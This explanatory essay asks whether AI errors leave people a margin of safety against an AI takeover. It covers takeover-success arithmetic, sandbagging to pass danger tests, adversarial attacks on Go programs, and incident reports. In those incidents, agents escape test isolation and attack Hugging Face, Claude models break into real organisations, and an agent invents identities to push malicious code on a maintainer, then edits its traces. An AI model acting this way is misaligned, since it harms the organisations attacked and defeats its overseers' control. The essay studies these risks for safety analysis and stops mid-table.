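If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. With a constant failure rate, each doubling replaces the chance of completing a given task with its square root. A plan that has a 10% chance of success today would have a 32% chance after four months, 56% after eight, and 75% after a year. With a k of 0.6 instead, the plan's chance of success would be 52% after one year and 83% after two.

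A margin that depends only on unreliability would therefore shrink quickly. If doubling took a year instead, and the rate stayed constant, the same rise from 10% to 75% would take three years.

METR's tasks cover only part of what a takeover would require, and METR expects time horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences may not delay a takeover for long. If an AI's horizon for dealing with governments is a thousand times shorter than its horizon for software, it would need about ten doublings to reach the current software horizon, which would take three years and four months at the same rate of growth. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work. To defend a lasting margin of safety, titotal would have to show that some abilities a takeover needs grow much more slowly, perhaps because an AI cannot practise them.

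### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

An average success rate doesn't show whether a second attempt at the same task would go better. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help with the tasks where its results were mixed, but not with the ones it always fails.

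Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this difference in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats across runs, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from run to run. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors show no consistent pattern.

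Suppose a model writes a piece of software many times and passes a check in 70% of the runs. Its error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is bias squared and 0.21 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.7. For a single pass-or-fail check, error incoherence always equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 70% to 90% on such a check becomes more "incoherent", although it fails a third as often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. Each model normally attempted each question or repair at least 30 times.

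Error incoherence rose in every setting as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, but the pattern also held when comparing attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error incoherence. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched back and forth between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

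When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, the models answered more accurately, and most became slightly more coherent. But when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its coherence fell by much more than this.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

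Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and five million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they got closer to the target, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Each model always made the same move from the same position, so the variance came from different starting points. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a model would act differently if it faced the same decision twice.

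The project grew out of a 2023 blog post in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Because the survey was so small, it mainly shows how a few people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent".

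### How much inconsistency protects people

Errors that change from run to run would make a long secret plan hard to keep on course, since an AI might undo at one step what it had achieved at another. But they are the easiest errors to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance was divided by E and the bias didn't change. If variance makes up half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers removes 48% of the total error and reduces variance's share of what remains to about 3%.

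This fits the experiment in which a small model completed a million moves by voting on each one. Voting and averaging both help little when an AI gets only one chance to act. Inconsistent errors therefore protect people most at steps where the AI cannot check its work beforehand or fix its mistakes afterwards.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that consistent errors, or bias, dominate instead. The same measure gives an error incoherence of at most about 17% on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, because most of the error comes from tasks it never completed. METR usually runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 might complete some of these occasionally if it were run more often. It probably failed them every time because they were too hard for it, so a large share of bias is not in itself evidence of a bad goal.

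### The argument over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. For instance, an AI running a nuclear power plant might get distracted by French poetry and let the reactor melt down. If they are right, the danger shifts from takeovers towards accidents, which could still be catastrophic.

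On LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion depends on using "incoherent" in two senses. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent is confused and undermines itself. By the paper's measure, a model could make almost no errors and still be almost completely incoherent, as long as its few errors were inconsistent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. The critic therefore sees no reason to expect a model with high error incoherence to be bad at pursuing goals that people don't share.

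This objection is right about the measure, because error incoherence describes the mix of a model's errors but not how many there are, and the safety margin depends on the number of plan-ending errors. In one commenter's example, a player who randomises perfectly in a game where that is the best strategy might also count as incoherent. Another suggests that a small gain in intelligence might make up for a large loss of coherence, so a less coherent agent could still permanently disempower a more coherent one. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees, but far more powerful.

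The critic also disputes the results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The smaller imitation optimisers had more bias because they were less able, which is not evidence about whether they had different goals. A model that hides its real goals could look friendly and inconsistent while researchers are measuring it.

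Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model does not automatically pursue a fixed goal, and almost no possible system of the same general kind would. The critic replies that almost none of them would produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces models that do. AI companies are also working hard to build systems that can pursue difficult goals for a long time.

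Another LessWrong critic questions the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question, because a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The questions themselves would then make the answers from long attempts more varied, whatever the model. Long attempts are less predictable for someone relying on a model under either explanation. But if the questions cause the effect, it is weak evidence about how future AI systems will behave on other tasks.

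One commenter partly defends the paper by relating it to the worry that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game had instead learned to run to the right, and it did so every time. Mostly inconsistent failures in powerful models would count somewhat against this worry. The commenter thinks the paper is extremely weak evidence that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

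One of the paper's authors replied that the criticisms were partly right. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence" in their blog post, call the results "a piece of evidence", and acknowledge that their method cannot measure hidden goals well. The paper's abstract still suggests that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

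This exchange casts less doubt on the finding about long attempts than on the claim about intelligence. The finding somewhat supports titotal's expectation that long plans will go wrong in unpredictable ways, but it doesn't show that errors will be frequent enough to stop a system that is good at checking its own work.

### Whether models know what they can do

An AI can plan around its errors only if it has some idea where they will occur. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this by asking models to predict their success on tasks before attempting them. They point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could give itself away with a single failed action, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more dangerous.

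In one experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell better than chance which tasks they were more likely to solve. Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose, but the other two families showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

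All the models remained overconfident, although they could see their earlier failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more, mainly because it took fewer risks. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Given their own estimates, the models made roughly rational decisions, so they lost money mostly because those estimates were too high.

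The last experiment used longer software repairs. The researchers asked each model for a new estimate after every action, expecting its predictions to improve as it learned more about the task. Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would eventually fail. GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

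*Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer models also overestimate how often they succeed at tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

If this overconfidence carried over to takeovers, it would make premature attempts more likely. Suppose an AI acts once it believes it has an 80% chance of success. Its real chance would be 67% if it overestimated by 13 points, and only 39% if it overestimated by 41. Overconfident AIs would act even sooner than those in titotal's simulation, whose estimates were right on average.

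Overconfidence might also expose an AI that tries to hide its abilities. To score just below a danger threshold on a test, the AI would have to know which questions it can answer. An overconfident AI would fail some questions on purpose and also miss some it expected to get right, so it would score lower than it intended. Barkan and colleagues think the gap would be large enough in current models for people to notice.

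There are reasons not to rely on this. Barkan and colleagues warn that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly, and Claude models were already getting better at it. The researchers also had to switch off extended reasoning in the first two experiments, which may have made the models' predictions worse. Sonnet 3.5 became much more cautious after a handful of failures. A misaligned AI could learn the same caution from its ordinary work, though that work would teach it little about judging the chances of a takeover.

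### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a model completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

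With few trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is somewhat lower than 3/n but still very high. An agent that completed all five of METR's longest tasks could still fail up to 45% of similar tasks.

The rule applies to claims that a model is safe as well as to claims that it has stopped making mistakes. If a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 trials will probably miss it, but a million uses will produce about a hundred such actions. An AI would face the same problem in judging whether it was ready to attempt a takeover. To confirm that it makes fewer than one plan-ending error in 20,000 steps, the limit given earlier for a thousand-step plan, it would need to complete about 60,000 steps without one, and it could openly rehearse few of them.

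These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one task a hundred times shows little about other tasks, especially if a model always succeeds at some and always fails at others. Nobody can randomly sample the steps of a future takeover, so even a very large test may leave out the steps that decide the outcome.

The tests also lack an opponent. When an agent repairs software for METR, nobody is trying to spot its mistakes, change the passwords or feed it false information. A failure rate measured this way averages over situations the testers chose, whereas an opponent would look for situations where the AI fails. If an AI fails in one situation out of 10,000, an opponent might never find that situation, or might find it and use it every time.

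## What superhuman game programs show about exploitable errors

Board games involve an opponent, unlike tests such as METR's. They also make it unusually easy to study how a weaker side can beat a stronger one. Ratings based on past results show which side is stronger before a game starts. Afterwards, researchers can use a stronger program or, in simpler games, an exact solution to check the moves for errors.

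Checking game programs against perfect play sometimes reveals many more errors than expected. Romein and Bal compared two top programs for the board game Awari with a database of perfect play. People had assumed the programs were almost perfect, but *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The strongest publicly available program is KataGo, which combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. It plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

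Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

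Training a new adversary against this protected version exposed a worse flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search. Against the ordinary version, it won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

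The adversary loses even to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a mistake that a human would avoid. For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make gross errors, and its confidence may stay high while it makes them.

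KataGo's developer suggested a likely cause in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a player must count the empty points next to it. The network may have learned a simple way of counting that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings of stones. Important cases of this kind come up only every few years in top professional play, so training would have done little to improve the method.

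One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

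KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. People needed a machine to find the ring attack but could then carry it out themselves. This offers some hope that people could use weaker, trusted AI systems to find flaws in a stronger one. This approach would require a copy of the stronger system that they could attack repeatedly.

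### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This soon stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after about 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

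Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would last. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practised much more against rings. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. New ring attacks beat all of these systems in a substantial share of games, even at high search settings:

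| System under attack | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the project. The rows come from different attackers, some trained longer than others, so they don't show whether KataGo became safer from one year to the next.

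Tseng and colleagues also found a new flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them once found. But resistance to one kind of ring didn't carry over well to the next, although people see little difference between them.

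Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the network's design causes it. They suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself. Such a program may never meet an opponent that plays strangely enough to expose its mistakes.

Since these experiments, KataGo has adopted a transformer design of its own. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against the ring attack, and the result for the earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume that they resist it. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, based on an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs.

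### The best human with a head start

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with two extra stones at the start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested he might need six stones.

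The conditions helped Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. He had also studied KataGo for months. Even so, International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with a two-stone head start. After the match, he still wasn't confident that he could win that way consistently.

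Shin won by limiting KataGo's chances to complicate the game. Early in the second game, he steered play into a familiar sequence of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board. In the third, he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. He thought KataGo was weak because it was "too perfect" and did not take desperate risks when it was behind.

The best human needed a two-stone handicap to win by ordinary play, whereas the expert who knew about the ring attack could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. The versions and settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but knowing about a single flaw clearly mattered more than a very large difference in skill.

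### Chess without a queen

Chess players have long used material odds to make a game between unequal players fair. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces. If the weaker player needs an extra rook to score 50%, the skill gap between them is worth a rook.

Until recently, a grandmaster could beat a superhuman chess engine that started without one of its knights. In 2020, David Smerdon beat Komodo five games to one with this handicap, known as knight odds. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman engine, then trained networks specifically for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of these networks won 14 games, drew two and lost two against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds per move.

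Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost to the chess program Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds. He then lost by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers. An even faster match at queen odds ended in a draw.

The rating a person needs for an even score depends on both the missing piece and the time available:

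| What Leela gives up | Time per player | Human rating needed for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s per move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | about 2400 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | about 2900 |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 3 min + 1 s per move | about 2580 (2860 on Lichess) |
| Queen | 3 min + 2 s per move | about 2770 on Lichess |

The first four ratings are on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where 2500 is roughly grandmaster level. The website Lichess uses its own scale, on which strong players' ratings are higher. The queen-odds figure comes from Kaufman in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. It dates from spring 2025 and applies when Leela moves first; the rating was 160 points lower when Leela moved second. A new network added about 50 points that December. An early version had performed at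 only about 1800 in somewhat slower games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

The figures for long games come mainly from a match on 29 November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In 31 games at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Leela moved at blitz speed, while its opponents had plenty of time and could win prize money.

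Comparing these games with earlier blitz games, Kaufman estimates that the longer time limit is worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When d is 600, this is 97%. A player strong enough to break even at rook odds in blitz would therefore win almost every game with enough time to think. If this carries over at all to a real conflict, people's head start in territory and factories would be worth much less against an AI that left them no time to think. The StarCraft argument that a better starting position can beat a more intelligent player doesn't account for this time pressure.

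Practice mattered too. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 games in which it started without its queen and the human without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one of them, the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead. He won 20 to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day, and said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds program had helped.

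Players can also prepare a whole opening in advance against these programs. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Blass complains that earlier games make it too easy to prepare against the queen-odds program. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against the knight-odds program with an old gambit. Still, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online records may make Leela look stronger than it is.

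### Making an error and having it punished

When Leela plays at odds, it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, because a perfect player with an extra rook would always win. It keeps the position complicated and often plays moves that would fail against perfect replies. A LessWrong commenter, who is unsure of the details, says Leela used to play worse when it searched further, because it found the refutations of its own best ideas. Those ideas were unsound, but they gave Leela its best chance against a human.

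The humans' errors were usually hard to see during the game. In Jerusalem, Leela won mostly through deep tactics rather than its opponents' obvious blunders. Kaufman later checked the games with Stockfish, another superhuman engine, which scores a player's accuracy by comparing the moves with its own analysis. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Without an engine, the losers might not have known where they went wrong.

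KataGo's errors can likewise go unexploited, even when its opponent suspects them. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin told Son that KataGo's second move in their first game may have been a mistake of about one point. The move was so unusual that it made a month of Shin's preparation useless, and he lost.

An error in a game helps the weaker side only if that side replies well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI makes ten serious errors during a takeover attempt. If people recognise one in five in time and can exploit half of those, they will on average benefit from only one of the ten. Someone who later used a better AI to review the full record might count all ten and conclude that the attempt had been hopeless.

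Some errors can ruin an AI's plan without an opponent to exploit them, as when a biological experiment fails. Games therefore show little about steps that depend on nature, and more about steps where an error ends the plan only if people are capable enough to catch it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The ring attack required a lot of practice. Wang and colleagues could let their adversarial program lose repeatedly without harm, and Xiong could lose on the first day and keep trying. People facing a real takeover attempt might have only one critical try, with no practice games against that opponent. They could rehearse if they had a copy of the AI, as its developers normally would. But the copy might behave differently if it recognised the rehearsal, whereas KataGo plays the same way whether or not it is being tested.

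An AI could practise against imitations of people too. The commenter who described Leela's search also believes that its networks trained against programs that imitate human players. A system with good models of how people respond might learn which of its errors they tend to miss. But it would still be practising on imitations, and people can respond to a takeover attempt in many more ways than to a chess move.

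KataGo also doesn't learn during a match, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably be suspicious the next time. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still looking for its flaws. KataGo learned to resist known attacks with little extra training, so an AI updated this way might fall for a trick only once or twice. A Go program that loses can play again, but one success against an AI could still be enough if people used it to shut the AI down.

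The rules of a game also restrict both sides. KataGo's opponent can only place a stone or pass, and cannot cut off the electricity. People would have more options against an AI outside a game, and Tseng and colleagues expect AI systems to be even harder to protect in open-ended settings. But a Go program has to answer every move, which lets an adversary lead it into a trap. A misaligned AI could decline to respond, choose when to act, and avoid situations where it had failed before.

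## What AI agents got wrong in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Games limit what both sides can do, but AI agents have also broken into real computer systems, whose owners could respond however they liked. None was attempting a takeover. Some were used for espionage in 2025, and most of those in 2026 were trying to pass tests of their hacking ability. Their mistakes still show what can happen when a fallible AI acts against real organisations. Some mistakes limited the harm and others caused it, and the companies running the agents sometimes took months to notice.

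### Invented findings in a spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

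Claude often overstated what it had found in this work and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The errors must have slowed the hackers down, but nobody knows by how much. Many attacks on well-defended organisations fail even when no AI is involved, so the failed intrusions are not evidence that Claude's fabrications saved those targets. Reviewing Claude's work seems to have taken little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. An invented login is easy to catch because it fails as soon as someone tries it. In the formula for long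 plans, Claude's error rate was high, but few of its errors ended the plan because people were there to catch and repair them, which an AI working alone would have to do itself.

Claude's mistakes don't seem to have exposed the campaign either. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then Claude had already extracted data from some of the targets. Anthropic could see only Claude's part in the operation, and outsiders have questioned how new it was. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. His criticism is about their methods and does not dispute the account of Claude's errors.

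### A false belief behind the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness in each task and retrieve a secret "flag" as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they reached both. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

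Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Most of the agents on the board faced tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

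OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had, but they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not exist. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer operated.

If so, the agents' error made the harm worse. Better-informed agents would still have cheated on the test, but they would have had little reason to break into another company. OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gives a similar account. METR considers this motive less important, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On either account, an agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test would not have needed anything from Hugging Face.

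The attack is also an example of correlated errors. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal model, and newcomers learned from the board that the scorer was strict. Together, the agents reached some goals that METR believes no single agent of similar ability could have reached, but their numbers did not make them more likely to question the shared belief. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

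Some agents also crashed their own machines while experimenting. Others thought Hugging Face's computers might be running the software they had to exploit, but found no sign of it. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

In the period METR studied, the agents failed at their own goal, because they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They still did damage while trying. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its users' data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

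The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some external process probably ended their runs. The attack also declined because the agents were finding little of use about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The agents' errors therefore helped to end the attack, but they probably mattered less than the unexplained stop on 12 July.

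### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the runs hit the same company, and the other two each hit a different organisation.

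Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the models did have access. When they came across real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise.

Three different models made this mistake, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

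| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's database, including several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran malicious software it had published | Suspected early on that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
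| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be unacceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026. It did not revise this conclusion even when real systems began to install the software. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, and the model then gained further access to that company's infrastructure. Mythos 5 had published the software on a public registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour.

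The internal model's main problem was its false belief, and the attack ended when the model corrected it. A true belief was not enough to stop Opus 4.7, which reasoned in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also attributes them to two alignment problems, one of which is motivated reasoning. This matters for the safety margin because motivated reasoning biases the model toward going ahead when it ought to stop, much as overconfidence would lead an AI to attempt a takeover too early. Such a bias makes an AI more likely to carry out a sound plan, but also more likely to expose itself by attempting a hopeless one.

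People's mistakes were just as important. Anthropic and Irregular failed to notice that the test environment was connected to the internet, and OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents impossible tasks. In these cases, neither the AI systems nor the people in charge of them understood the situation, and the harm would not have happened without errors by both.

### The maintainer who refused

An incident at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the best support for the view that an AI's mistakes protect people. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two,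 in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files to other people, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious examined it in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

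The agent failed at the kind of step where titotal expects AI systems to fail. It had to deceive people it knew little about, could not check its work beforehand, and met someone who was paying attention. Its unusual data transfers also set off an alert at AISI. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had never seen a clearer example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

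However, the agent was still considering how to continue after the refusal when AISI stopped it. AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because it depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each maintainer had a 90% chance of refusing such code, independently of the others. An agent that tried twenty projects would have an 88% chance of getting its code into at least one. If each refusal also had a 10% chance of exposing the agent and ending its attempts, an agent that kept trying until it succeeded or was exposed would succeed about 53% of the time.

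The cause of the behaviour is less clear. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its remit. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

### How late people noticed

In most of these cases, the dates that matter are when the agents acted, when the organisation running them found out, and when it told anyone else. The table also includes an incident in a test of Google's Gemini model and activity by OpenAI's agents at a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

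| Incident | When it happened | When those running the AI knew | When they told others | Time before they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
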